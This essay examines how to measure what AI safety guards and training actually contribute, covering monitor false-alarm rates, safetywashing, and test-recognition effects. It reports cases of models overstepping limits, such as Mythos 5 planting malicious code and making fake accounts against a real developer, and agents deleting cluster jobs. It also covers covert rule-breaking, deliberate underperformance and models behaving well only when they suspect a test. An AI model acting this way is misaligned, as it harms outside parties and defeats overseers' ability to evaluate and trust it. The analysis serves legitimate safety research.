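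The guarded Claude agents were safer, but this doesn't show that Anthropic has the better guard, because nearly all of the difference was there without the guards. Anthropic reports that the success rate without guards was 0.09% on average for the Claude models and 19.03% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Code's guard lowered the rate by 0.09 percentage points and Codex's by 13.2.

The 0.09% is about 2 successes in 2,160 attacks. At that rate, a guard that did nothing would have a 14% chance of a perfect score, or more if repeated runs of the same scenario tend to turn out alike.

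### Test sets with far more misbehaviour than real use

Half of the tasks in *AgentBoundary* are harmful, and every run in the Trajectory Labs test contains an attack. Such test sets are *enriched*, meaning they have a far higher rate of misbehaviour than deployment does. Researchers have good reason to build them, because if an agent misbehaves once in 2,000 runs, collecting 100 examples from ordinary use takes about 200,000 runs.

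A test set enriched with harmful cases measures a monitor's catch rate efficiently, because every harmful case tests the monitor. It can't measure how much harm the monitor will prevent or what share of its alarms will be real, since both depend on how common misbehaviour is in actual use.

*PreAct-Bench* (2026) shows how much the share of a monitor's alarms that are real depends on how common misbehavior is. It contains 1,000 sequences of actions, half of which end in something unethical, and a monitor has to predict the ending from the innocent-looking steps before it. Gemma3-27B caught 86% of the unethical sequences, and its published scores imply a false alarm rate of about 14%. With that even split, about 86% of its alarms would be real. Under the paper's assumption that only 8% of sequences were unethical, the share fell to 35%.

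Even 8% is probably far too high an estimate of how often models misbehave. *PreAct-Bench* uses the share of user queries that are malicious, roughly 8%, as a stand-in, and acknowledges that models misbehave at a different rate. If misbehaviour were as common as calculator hacking in GPT-5.4, and the monitor performed as it did on the benchmark, only about 1 in 460 alarms would be real.

GPT-5.4 did better as a monitor, and all of its alarms were real even at 8%, though it missed 31% of the unethical sequences. If it raised no false alarms on 500 ethical sequences, its actual false alarm rate could still be as high as 0.6%. At that rate, with 1 harmful sequence in 1,000, about nine in ten of its alarms would be false.

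One remedy is to multiply the enriched result by how often such cases occur in real use. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) multiplies a model's failure rate in each category of harm by how often people make that kind of request. The same calculation works for a guard. Aligner prevented 14.8 unsafe runs per 100 covert tasks on DeepSeek V4 Flash. If 1 in 1,000 real tasks were covert, it would prevent about 15 unsafe runs per 100,000 tasks. If 1 in 100,000 were covert, it would prevent about 0.15.

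Without that second number, results on difficult prompts can be a poor guide to behavior in deployment. OpenAI keeps sets of prompts on which earlier models misbehaved. Williams and colleagues looked at types of forbidden content whose real rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models. The difficult prompts correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 54% of cases, compared with 92% for simulated deployment.

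The catch rate also depends on which harmful cases the testers choose. Claude Code's guard missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data, but 17% of 52 dangerous actions that Claude attempted in real sessions. The real cases are the better guide, although with only 52 of them the 95% interval runs from about 9% to 30%. A later version missed 7% of synthetic attacks from the safety company Apollo Research, but Anthropic warns against treating that as the miss rate in real use.

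Harmless test cases need as much care as harmful ones. Axelsson discussed a US military evaluation in which detectors caught far fewer attacks when the attacks were new to them, but their false alarm rates did not rise correspondingly. He suspected this was because the testers had varied the attacks but not the kind of harmless traffic. A monitor's false alarm rate may rise when users start giving an agent new kinds of work.

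### A guard that replaces a person

The comparisons so far have been between a guard and no guard, but Claude Code's guard replaces a system that asks the user to approve risky actions. When Anthropic first reported the 17% miss rate, it said whether this was acceptable "depends on what you're comparing against". The guard would be a substantial improvement for people who had switched off approvals, but arguably worse for people who reviewed every action carefully.

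Anthropic later measured how carefully people review approval requests. It hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 13.6% of these commands, and the guard blocked 89%. The guard therefore stopped about 75 percentage points more than the testers did, and 89 points more than no review would have. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than real users. Because every session contained a planted command, the study can't show how often a guard would prevent harm in ordinary work.

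Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the guard. Users weren't randomly assigned to a mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. If guarded sessions were flagged three times as often, they would have 7.2 cases of serious harm for every 6.3 in the same number of sessions with manual approval.

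### Rare events with severe consequences

A developer may reasonably want a guard even if no test can show an average effect. If 1 run in 100,000 would destroy data worth $1 million, the expected loss is $10 per run, and a guard that stops 83% of such events saves $8.30 per run. The guard is worth having if running it and dealing with its false alarms costs less than that. By the earlier formula, demonstrating the reduction directly would take more than a million runs per arm, so a smaller test that finds no difference is very weak evidence against the guard.

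Anthropic gives two examples of such events, both of which the guard blocked. In one long session, Claude tried to kill processes on about 2,000 pods (groups of programs running on a computing cluster) and queued deletions that would have shut down training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. In another, after a report failed to upload to an internal drive, Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site.

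Blocked actions like these are unusually direct evidence because the log records what the agent was about to do. If a reviewer confirms that the action would have been harmful and that no backup or access control would have stopped it, the guard can be credited with preventing it, and no separate test without the guard is needed. But Anthropic chose these incidents as illustrations, so they can't be used to estimate how often such events occur.

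For the rarest events, the default rate may be impossible to measure. Williams and colleagues point out that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of 1 million; the chance is about 10%. They suggest sampling more heavily from the conversations most likely to go wrong and then correcting the estimate for the oversampling, although this would still miss failures that only a new model's abilities make possible.

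The catch rate for severe events is uncertain too, because these events may look quite different from test cases. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, its guard had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as approved by the user. A useful test would therefore plant severe actions in sessions where the user has approved something similar but less dangerous.

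## Newer models that score safer: general capability and recognition of tests

A new model can score better on safety tests than its predecessor even if the developer did no additional safety work. The new model is usually more capable, and capability alone raises some safety scores. It may also be better at recognising tests, and behave well because it has recognised one. The older model is therefore a poor substitute for a version of the new model without the safety work.

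### Safety benchmarks that follow capability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, measured how closely safety benchmarks track general capability:

1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, such as school maths, medical questions and common sense. They rescaled each benchmark to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that they could combine them.
2. They used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of benchmarks on which the models differ most. Model i's capability score is Σⱼ wⱼBᵢⱼ, where Bᵢⱼ is its rescaled score on benchmark j and wⱼ is that benchmark's weight. This single number captured 70.8% of the variation among the chat models.
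3. They ranked the models by capability and again by each safety benchmark, and calculated the Spearman correlation between the two rankings.

If no models tie, the Spearman correlation is 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. It is 100% if the rankings are identical and −100% if one reverses the other. With five models, swapping two adjacent models in one of two identical rankings lowers it to 90%.

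As a yardstick, the capability benchmarks correlated with each other at 67.5% on average. Ren and colleagues treat anything below 40% as low. In the table, a positive correlation means that more capable models scored as safer. (The two calibration rows use accuracy on the same questions in place of the capability score.)

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
| --- | --- | --- |
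| Brier score | Calibration: whether confidence matches accuracy | 95.5% |
| QuALITY | Questions about long texts | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising right and wrong in everyday situations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Quality of replies in conversation | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science questions | 77.7% |
| BBQ, disambiguated | Social bias when the text contains the answer | 76.8% |
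| Chatbot Arena | Which of two replies users prefer | 62.1% |
| Discrim-Eval | Discrimination in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Stereotypes | 28.5% |
| RMS calibration error | Calibration, by another formula | 20.1% |
| BBQ, ambiguous | Social bias when the text doesn't contain the answer | −37.3% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Harmful or power-seeking choices in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Repeating the answer the user prefers | −66.8% |

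QuALITY and GPQA are in the table because researchers use them to study how to supervise models with more knowledge than their supervisors. A developer could raise its scores on the first eight benchmarks by training a larger model and then advertise the result as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues call this *safetywashing*.

A benchmark's name doesn't reliably show which group it belongs to. Both halves of BBQ count as tests of bias, but the disambiguated half mostly tests reading comprehension. The two calibration measures also behave very differently. The Brier score can be useful for comparing two calibration techniques on one model, but between models it mostly reflects accuracy. A measure that works for evaluating a technique can therefore mislead when used to compare model generations.

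The correlations are fairly uncertain because they are based on 26 models. The 62.1% correlation for Chatbot Arena has a 95% interval of roughly 30 to 80%, and the interval should be wider because some of the models belong to the same family. The difference between the ETHICS and sycophancy correlations is far too large for this uncertainty to matter.

### Why the correlation can't assign credit

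More capable models may also have had more safety training, since developers with the money to build them can also afford more safety training. If so, safety training could explain some of the correlation between capability and safety scores.

Ren and colleagues partly answer this by repeating the analysis on 27 base models. TruthfulQA scores correlated with capability at 69.7% and MT-Bench scores at 64.2%, somewhat less than in the chat models. Base models have had no post-training, so safety training at that stage can't explain these correlations, though cleaner pretraining data might. Sycophancy got worse with capability in both groups, with a correlation of −65.6% in the base models.

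A high correlation between capability and safety scores shows that capability could explain why one model scores safer than another, but not how much safety training improved either one's score. If safety training added 20 points to every chat model's score, the models would keep the same order and the correlation would be unchanged. Concluding from a correlation of 81% that capability produced 81% of the improvement would therefore be the opposite mistake.

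To divide the credit between capability and safety training, researchers would need to know how the score grows with capability when there is no safety training. Suppose it grows by 8 points per unit of capability, and a new model is 2 units more capable than its predecessor and scores 20 points higher. Capability would then account for 16 of those points, leaving 4 for safety training and everything else that changed. Comparing models from the same generation with and without the safety training would measure its effect more directly.

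These models date from 2024 or earlier, and many of the benchmarks consist of questions rather than tasks. Recent tests of agents suggest that greater capability can make models behave worse.

### An attack replayed on eight models

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access on and safety filters off. The model attacked a real software developer who was not involved in the test. It submitted malicious code to the developer's project and created fake accounts to press for the code's approval. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs.

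Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, then tested whether other models would do the same. They used 100 simulated scenarios, each of which gave a model a hacking exercise with a defined target and a summary of its failed attempts so far. Another model simulated the computers and websites that the tested model tried to reach. The team recorded how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise, and the reasons models gave for not doing so.

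| Model | Runs | Attempted delivery | Main reason for holding back |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical barriers |
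| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |

Mythos 5 attempted an attack 60% of the time, while the three Claude models released after it almost never did. The drop is too large to be chance, since the margin of error on the 60% would be only about 10 points even if all five runs of a scenario counted as one.

In this test, greater capability seems to lead to more attacks, so it doesn't directly explain the fall either. Mythos 5 attacked far more often than the less capable Opus 4.8, and each newer OpenAI model attacked more often than the one before it. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that obstacles a stronger model can get around, such as a website's sign-up checks, may have held back the weaker models.

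GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored 0%, but GPT-5.5 mostly gave practical reasons for not attacking, so it might attack if the obstacles were smaller, and a more skilled successor might attack even if they weren't. The 8% for Opus 4.8 may also be too low, because in 153 of its 200 runs its long reasoning filled its context window (the amount of text it can handle at once) before the test was over.

The study also supports the distinction between knowing what is right and doing it, which is the difference between what ETHICS and the sycophancy test measure. In a replay of the original incident, Mythos 5 often continued its attack in situations where it said, when asked separately, that the attack would harm a real person. A benchmark made up only of such questions would have scored it as safe.

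### An unusually bad predecessor

How much a new model has improved also depends on which older model it is compared with. In September 2026, Anthropic published a similar simulation, based mainly on other incidents in which its models had attacked real systems. Anthropic counted the runs in which a model took at least one severely harmful action, such as faking an identity or planting a malicious software package. Mythos 5.1 did so in 33% of runs, compared with 82% for Mythos 5 and 31% for Opus 5.

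The newer models improved on Mythos 5 by about 50 points. But Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 had rates of 21% and 22%, so by this measure the newer models were no safer than these older ones. The flight instructors who thought praise did harm had the same problem, because they judged each attempt against an exceptional one. People are most likely to compare a new model with its predecessor when the predecessor has just done something terrible, and in that comparison a model with ordinary safety training would probably look like an improvement too.

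The two studies also differ on how safe the newer models are. Opus 5 has a rate of 1% in one study and 31% in Anthropic's, which counted a wider range of actions and used an automated auditor that tries to provoke misbehaviour. The size of the improvement therefore depends on the test as well as on the older model used for comparison.

### Two kinds of recognition with opposite effects

A model in a simulated test may notice that its surroundings are simulated or, separately, that someone is testing its alignment (whether it acts as people intend).

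A model that thinks its surroundings are simulated may attack because it expects no one to get hurt. The test would then exaggerate how dangerous the model is in real use. A model that thinks someone is checking its alignment may hold back, which would make it look safer than it is.

Järviniemi and colleagues looked for both in the models' written reasoning. GPT-6 Astra stated that the results of its commands were fabricated in 89% of runs, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and under 10% for the others. The rise in attacks across OpenAI's three models therefore has a rival explanation, since the model that attacked most was also the one that most often identified the simulation. (The attacks still broke the rules of the exercise.)

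Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs, although it identified the purpose in 45% of cases when the team asked afterwards. The newer Claude models suspected a test much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues do not attribute the fall in attacks to better alignment, because greater awareness of the test could also explain it.

If Mythos 5.1 had the same underlying tendency to attack as Mythos 5, recognising the test could explain the whole fall only if it stopped more than 99% of the attacks the model would otherwise have made. If the model recognised the test much less often than that, something else must have improved too. But written reasoning doesn't show how often a model recognises a test, because a model can recognise one without writing it down. The gap between 2% and 45% shows how much the answer can depend on the method of measurement.

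### Holding recognition fixed

A model's overall attack rate combines its behaviour in runs where it recognises the test with its behaviour in the rest:

attack rate = r × a + (1 − r) × b

where r is the share of runs in which it recognises the test, a is its attack rate in those runs, and b is its attack rate in the others.

Suppose an old model recognises 10% of tests. It attacks in 2% of the runs it recognises as tests and 40% of the runs it doesn't, so its overall attack rate is 36.2%. A new model that behaves the same way in each case but recognises 90% of tests has an overall rate of 5.8%. The score has improved by about 30 percentage points, but the new model is no safer when it doesn't recognise a situation as a test. In real use, where both models should rarely think they are being tested, both would attack at a rate of nearly 40%.

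Comparing the two models at the same level of test recognition shows whether the new one behaves better even when it doesn't suspect a test. It does if b, the rate of harmful behavior in those cases, has fallen, but not if the only change is a rise in r, the rate at which the model recognizes tests.

The simplest way to do this is to sort the runs by what the models wrote. Anthropic did something similar for the belief that the environment was fake. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 reached this conclusion less often than Mythos 5, and when they did reach it, they were less likely to take severely harmful actions. This is evidence that their behaviour changed by more than the change in this belief explains. The comparison doesn't cover suspicion of an alignment test, which AISI couldn't rule out as an explanation.

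Sorting also has a weakness that a larger sample wouldn't fix. The runs in which a model suspects a test may be those with the most tempting or least realistic scenarios. The remaining runs would then cover different scenarios for each model, which could explain a difference in attack rates.

A stronger check is to change what the model has reason to believe. In the replay of the incident, Järviniemi and colleagues edited Mythos 5's summary of its earlier work, adding up to 16 clarifications that the developer was a real person outside the exercise. After about four, Mythos 5 usually answered correctly when asked whether the attack was harmful and out of scope. But with 16 clarifications, it still continued to attack in all 25 runs. A section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" reduced this to 3 runs in 25. Mythos 5 had claimed that its targets were simulated, but evidence against this barely changed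 its behaviour, so a sincere belief that they were simulated explains the attacks poorly.

Opus 5.5 never attacked in this replay. But the clarifications tested whether it mattered that the victim was real, and they did not hide that the scenario might be an alignment test. Järviniemi and colleagues say the improvement in Opus 5.5 may be partly due to its greater awareness of such tests.

Another approach is to make the test harder to recognise. Anthropic took the records of three real incidents, cut each one off just before a harmful step, and let other models choose the next action. The records contain replies from real websites, so there were no simulated replies that could reveal the test.

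| Share of models' next steps that did not continue the attack | Mythos 5 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos 5 incident | about 23% | 100% | about 85% |
| Internal research model incident | about 38% | near 0% | about 75% |

In the third incident, which involved Opus 4.7, Mythos 5.1 held back in about 82% of cases and Opus 5 in just under half. Mythos 5.1 therefore keeps its advantage in a more realistic setting, while Opus 5's advantage depends heavily on the incident. This makes it harder to attribute all of Mythos 5.1's improvement to recognizing simulations. But each test covers a single step and starts from another model's actions, and the newer models may still have suspected they were being tested.

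Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, built a test setup that models could not reliably distinguish from real deployment. They used it to look for sabotage of safety research, and UK AISI reports finding none in three earlier Claude models. Using a similar setup for the hacking scenarios would keep test recognition low for both generations, but may not eliminate it, because models could still tell alignment tests from ordinary use when prompted.

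### What Anthropic's training evidence adds

Anthropic has some evidence that training contributed to the improvement. It built 12 scenarios to measure *biased reasoning*, in which a model explains away a rule or warning sign so it can continue its task. A model graded each run from 1 (best) to 10. Mythos 5 averaged about 4, while Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 averaged below 2.

Opus 5 improved during reinforcement learning, from an average of about 4.4 early on to 1.7 at the end. This is better evidence than a comparison between generations because it follows a single model, but the model was also becoming more capable at the same time. Mythos 5.1 already averaged about 1.9 at the early stage, so most of its advantage over Mythos 5 must have come from something before that stage.

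Anthropic also found that adding more alignment exercises to reinforcement learning reduced biased reasoning on the same test. Because this changed a specific part of training, it supports a claim about training much more directly, and it makes general capability a less likely explanation. However, the scenarios were simulated, and the extra exercises could have taught the model to recognize an alignment test.

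### Training against covert actions

OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research had already tried to separate changes in behaviour from test recognition. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues trained OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to reason about written principles against deception before acting. They measured *covert actions*, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test, in 26 evaluations that differed from the training tasks.

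| Covert actions | Before training | After training | Effect (points) | Share removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o3 | 13% | 0.4% | 12.6 | 97% |
| o4-mini | 8.7% | 0.3% | 8.4 | 97% |

Both models already avoided covert actions in most cases, but the training removed nearly all the remaining covert actions. Each comparison is between two versions of the same model, so a difference in capability between generations can't explain the result.

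Test recognition could still explain the safer scores. The models' reasoning often showed that they knew someone was evaluating their alignment. The team altered that reasoning to make the models more or less aware of the evaluation, and found that covert actions fell when awareness was raised and rose when it was lowered. Because the team changed awareness deliberately, this is evidence that recognition affects behaviour. Sorting runs by what the models wrote could show only a correlation.

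Schoen and colleagues therefore could not rule out that recognition of tests caused part of the reduction. Their experiment shows that awareness can lower the rate of covert actions, but how much it contributed depends on how much more aware the training made the models. The most informative figures would be the rates before and after training with awareness suppressed in both versions. For example, if o3's rate fell from 20% to 1% under those conditions, most of the reported improvement would be a real change in behaviour, but if it fell only to 15%, most of that improvement would probably disappear in real use.

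Even that comparison would be imperfect, because rewriting a model's reasoning may not remove what the model has recognised but not written down, and it can introduce reasoning the model would never have produced. A test that is realistic from the start avoids the second problem, so there is good reason to use both methods and see whether they agree.

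## Which comparisons alignment papers report

Testing an untreated model is usually easy, unlike stopping a model from recognising a test. Readers can see a technique's effect only if the researchers also tested the untreated model and published the comparison.

The table below shows what ten papers and company reports compared their treated models with. One of the oldest, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), describes InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 trained with RLHF. One of the newest is *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026). The ten cover RLHF, refusal training, unlearning and safety classifiers, and seven date from 2025 or 2026. All ten include measurements of an untreated model, but we can't infer how common this is from them, because they were chosen for their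 informative comparisons and are not a representative sample.

| Source | Technique | Untreated model | Further comparisons include |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ouyang and colleagues | RLHF | GPT-3 | Prompted GPT-3; supervised fine-tuning alone; GPT-3 tuned on other instructions |
| Bai and colleagues, *Constitutional AI* | Feedback from an AI | Pretrained model | Feedback from people; training for helpfulness alone; ablations |
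| Thaker and colleagues, *Guardrail Baselines* | Unlearning | Model before unlearning | A prompt; a filter |
| Schoen and colleagues | Training against covert actions | o3 and o4-mini before training | Awareness of the test raised and lowered |
| Maini and colleagues | Safety pretraining, including refusals | Model with ordinary pretraining | Kinds of data added one at a time |
| *AgentBoundary* | Guard for agents | Bare agents | Guard without its special training; a rival guard |
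| Latif and colleagues | Post-training, including refusals | OLMo 3 base model | Each stage of training |
| Khan and colleagues | Unlearning | Model before unlearning | Retain-only model |
| Anthropic, Claude Code's auto mode | Safety classifier | Agents without the classifier | Human reviewers |
| Pathmanathan and Huang | Choosing the safest of eight answers | A single answer | Random choice; other ways of choosing |

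### How InstructGPT compares with a prompt

InstructGPT's evaluation includes an untreated model, a prompted baseline, a rough matched control, ablations and 95% intervals.

OpenAI's contractors compared how different models answered customers' requests. They preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to those of GPT-3 at the same size in 85% of cases (plus or minus 3 points). This fell to 71% (plus or minus 4 points) when GPT-3's prompt included examples of instructions being followed.

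On the preference-score scale that Anthropic used, these two figures convert to a 1.7-point lead for InstructGPT over GPT-3 alone and a 0.9-point lead over GPT-3 with a prompt, so the prompt closed about half of the gap. Two researchers each spent an hour trying out prompts, and the team used the prompt that scored best with its reward model. InstructGPT's training used about 13,000 requests for supervised fine-tuning and 33,000 for the reward model.

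The rough control tests whether any large set of instructions would have worked as well. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples from each of two public collections, FLAN and T0. Both models did about as well as prompted GPT-3. Contractors preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model in 78% of cases and to the T0 model in 79%. Since the control models were trained on far more examples than InstructGPT, the amount of training can't explain InstructGPT's advantage.

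Customers had written most of the test requests for early InstructGPT models, which could put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, so the team also compared the models on requests that customers had written for GPT-3. The results were similar.

### The toxicity claim as an effect over the default

These comparisons all concern which answers people prefer. On safety, the paper's summary reports that InstructGPT produces "about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3" when both models are told to be respectful. The reduction depends heavily on that instruction, as the average toxicity scores for the largest models show. An automatic detector scored each model's continuations of 5,000 sentence openings, and lower scores are better.

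| Average toxicity | No instruction | Told to be respectful | Told to be biased and offensive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3 | 0.231 | 0.233 | 0.285 |
| Supervised fine-tuning alone | 0.211 | 0.199 | 0.256 |
| InstructGPT | 0.234 | 0.196 | 0.400 |

With the respectful instruction, InstructGPT's average toxicity score is 0.037 lower than GPT-3's, a reduction of 16%. The 25% figure is based on a count of toxic outputs, while the table shows average scores, so the two need not match. Without the instruction, InstructGPT is no less toxic than GPT-3.

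Neither giving GPT-3 the instruction nor training without the instruction reduced toxicity, but the two together did. This is another interaction like the one between pretraining stories and post-training. It seems to arise because the training taught the model to follow instructions, whether polite or offensive. When told to be offensive, InstructGPT was much more toxic than GPT-3 (last column). That fits how OpenAI trained it, since the contractors who supplied the training data put helpfulness to the user first, even when a request was potentially harmful.

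Supervised fine-tuning alone accounts for 0.034 of the 0.037, so reinforcement learning added almost nothing to this result. But human raters found that the supervised model's text followed least well from the sentence openings, and Ouyang and colleagues suspect that it wrote very short or degenerate continuations. Some of its low toxicity may therefore be due to how little it wrote.

The summary also reports that, on tasks such as summarising a text, GPT-3 made up information in 41% of cases and InstructGPT in 21%. This is a drop of 20 percentage points, or about half.

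On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, InstructGPT's advantage over GPT-3 depends heavily on the prompt both models receive. When the prompt contained six sample questions and answers, 25.1% of GPT-3's answers and 68.9% of InstructGPT's were both true and informative, a gap of 44 points. When the prompt also included an instruction to reply "I have no comment" unless certain, the figures were 24.2% and 31.5%, a gap of 7 points.

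The same test shows how a prompted baseline can look better than it is. GPT-3 gave true answers 28.4% of the time with the sample questions and 57.0% with only the instruction, but the share of answers that were both true and informative fell from 25.1% to 22.6%. GPT-3 became more truthful by declining to answer, much as Anthropic's early models became more harmless by being evasive.

### Constitutional AI and scores that can't give a default rate

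In *Constitutional AI*, a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles, and another copy of the model is trained on the revisions. That copy is trained further by reinforcement learning, in which an AI rather than a person picks the more harmless of two answers. Bai and colleagues compared the result with models trained on human feedback, and included the pretrained model in the test as the starting point of those runs.

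They report that their models are "significantly more harmless than the RLHF and SL-CAI models" (SL-CAI is the version before reinforcement learning). This claim can't be restated as an effect over the default rate, because the scores are Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. On the usual scale, if one model is d points ahead of another, the chance that people prefer its answer is

1/(1 + 10^(−d/400))

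A lead of 100 points means that people prefer its answer 64% of the time. It doesn't show how often either model is harmful. Two models that never give a harmful answer could even be far apart, because the graders had instructions to choose the less evasive of two harmless answers. (A separate measure rates harmfulness from 0 to 4, but the paper plots it without giving the averages.)

The comparison with human feedback is close to a matched control, because the team deliberately used the same training prompts for all the reinforcement learning runs. But the AI-feedback runs also started from a model already trained on revised answers, while the human-feedback runs started from a pretrained model. The human feedback also favoured evasive answers, which the graders in this test marked down. Some of the advantage of AI feedback may therefore come from its better starting point and from principles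 that matched the graders' criteria.

### Deliberative alignment and percentages of percentages

Deliberative alignment teaches a reasoning model the text of its developer's safety rules and trains it to think about them before answering. OpenAI introduced the method for its o-series models in *Deliberative alignment* (2024), writing that it "achieves highly precise adherence" to the rules. That claim describes the finished model, so readers can't tell from it how much the training contributed. Schoen and colleagues did compare o3 before and after training with a version of the method, and found that it cut the model's rate of covert actions by 12.6 percentage points.

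Other researchers have adapted the method for open models. *STAR-1* (2025) sorts harmful instructions into eight categories, adds the policy for each category, and has the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 write answers that reason about the policy. Pathmanathan and Huang trained six small models on reasoning of this kind written by seven other models, some of which were smaller than the models being trained. The small models still gave unsafe answers, but when asked the same question eight times, they often answered safely more than half the time.

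That suggested choosing among the eight answers. The pair found that unsafe answers tend to look more like the model's behaviour before the training, so they compared the activations at the end of each answer in the trained and original models and chose the answer with the lowest similarity. On three sets of harmful requests, they report an average reduction in attack success of "28.2% in DAN, 31.3% in WildJailbreak and 35.4% in StrongREJECT".

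These are percentages of the starting rate, not percentage points. A 28.2% reduction prevents 14 successful attacks per hundred attempts if half succeeded before, but only 1.4 if 5% did, so readers need the starting rates to work out the effect.

The paper does have a good matched control for generating eight answers, picking one of them at random. That changed attack success by less than 3% on all three sets, so the improvement comes from how the answer is chosen. Choosing the answer in which the model was most confident raised attack success by 46 to 87%.

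The models made safer choices, but their scores fell by 7.6% on school maths and 11.4% on general knowledge, a loss the summary describes as minimal.

The comparison starts from models already trained with deliberative alignment, so it measures only the effect of the selection method. The paper's term "base models" could also mislead a hurried reader, because it refers to Instruct versions that their developers had already post-trained. Their default rate is therefore not that of a model that has only been pretrained.

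### Why removing one part at a time isn't enough

Lipton and Steinhardt complained in 2018 that papers often fail to identify which of several changes produced an improvement. Ablations address this problem. Researchers usually remove one part of a new method at a time, starting each time from the complete method.

Each part of a method can appear to help even when the method as a whole makes the model less safe. Suppose a method has three parts and the treated model is safe in 95% of cases. Removing the first part lowers this to 90%, removing the second to 91%, and removing the third to 93%. If the untreated model is safe in 96% of cases, a developer would do better to drop the whole method.

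A safety technique can get credit for harmlessness the base model already had when one part of the technique repairs damage done by another. In *AgentBoundary*, for example, the guard's special training only made up for the safety that GPT-5.5 lost when a second model rewrote its reasoning.

A method's k parts can be combined in 2^k ways. Removing one part at a time tests k + 1 of these combinations: the complete method and the k versions with one part missing. With three parts, this tests four of the eight combinations and leaves out the version with none of the parts, which would take one more row in the table.

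Ablations can also make a useful part look useless. If two parts do the same job, removing either one alone changes little. Only removing both would show their joint effect.

Bai and colleagues ran several ablations of their revision step. Asking the model to criticise its answer before revising it helped small models but made no noticeable difference to large ones. Using more principles didn't improve harmlessness scores, but revising repeatedly did. The comparison for repeated revisions includes the original answer, so it also shows whether revising is better than not revising.

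However, the unrevised answers came from a model trained only to be helpful, which is usually more likely to help with harmful requests, so the improvement from revision is measured from an unusually low starting point. Either a pretrained model or a helpful-only model can serve as the untreated model, but the two comparisons measure different things, and a paper that reports an effect should say which model it used.

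### What audits have counted

In a pilot study of research practice in alignment papers, Navaie coded ten papers: four on RLHF, three on red teaming and safety evaluation, two on interpretability and one on robustness.

| Practice | Papers out of ten |
| --- | --- |
| Substantive statement of limitations or remaining risk | 9 |
| Worst-case or adversarial results | 4 |
| Transparency and disclosure | 1 |
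| Complete reporting | 1 |
| Independent verification of the central claim | 0 |

None of the ten papers cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external red-team study of its main claim. With so few papers, the true share could still be fairly high. The upper end of the study's 95% interval is 27.8%, calculated as z²/(n + z²) for zero cases among n papers, where z is 1.96. Navaie coded all ten papers alone, and a larger study with two coders and at least 30 papers is under way.

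The pilot did not record whether papers tested an untreated model. A separate audit of eight well-known papers, including InstructGPT and *Constitutional AI*, comes closer. It scores each paper 0, 1 or 2 for how well its evidence supports its claims, and a 2 requires clear baselines, enough experimental detail and some check of robustness. Every group of papers averaged 1. That average can't show whether baselines were the problem, because a paper with excellent baselines could still score 1 if it lacked experimental detail or a robustness check.

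No published audit appears to measure how often alignment papers omit the untreated model from their comparisons. A random sample of about 100 papers would be enough to estimate the share to within 10 percentage points.

Audits in neighbouring fields have found a related problem, in which papers include a baseline but make it too weak. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar, 2026) describes two of these audits. Chandak and colleagues (2025) re-examined seven papers that credited reinforcement learning with better reasoning, and found that the papers significantly underreported the models' scores before training, compared with scores published elsewhere. McGreivy and Hakim (2024) looked at 76 papers that claimed machine learning could solve a class of equations faster than standard numerical methods. Of these, 60 (79%) understated how well the standard methods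 perform.

A weak baseline can mislead readers more than a missing one, because it gives them a precise but wrong estimate of the effect. If a treated model is safe in 90% of cases and the untreated model in 80%, the effect is 10 points. If poor settings lower the untreated model's measured rate to 60%, the effect appears to be 30 points.

Stoltz and colleagues suggest that such errors can come from the wording of the prompt, a limit on text length, or software that misreads answers. In reasoning tests, these problems usually lower the base model's score and make training look better. In safety tests they can raise the base model's score, because most scorers count nonsense as harmless. The base model then seems more harmless than it is, and the training gets too little credit.

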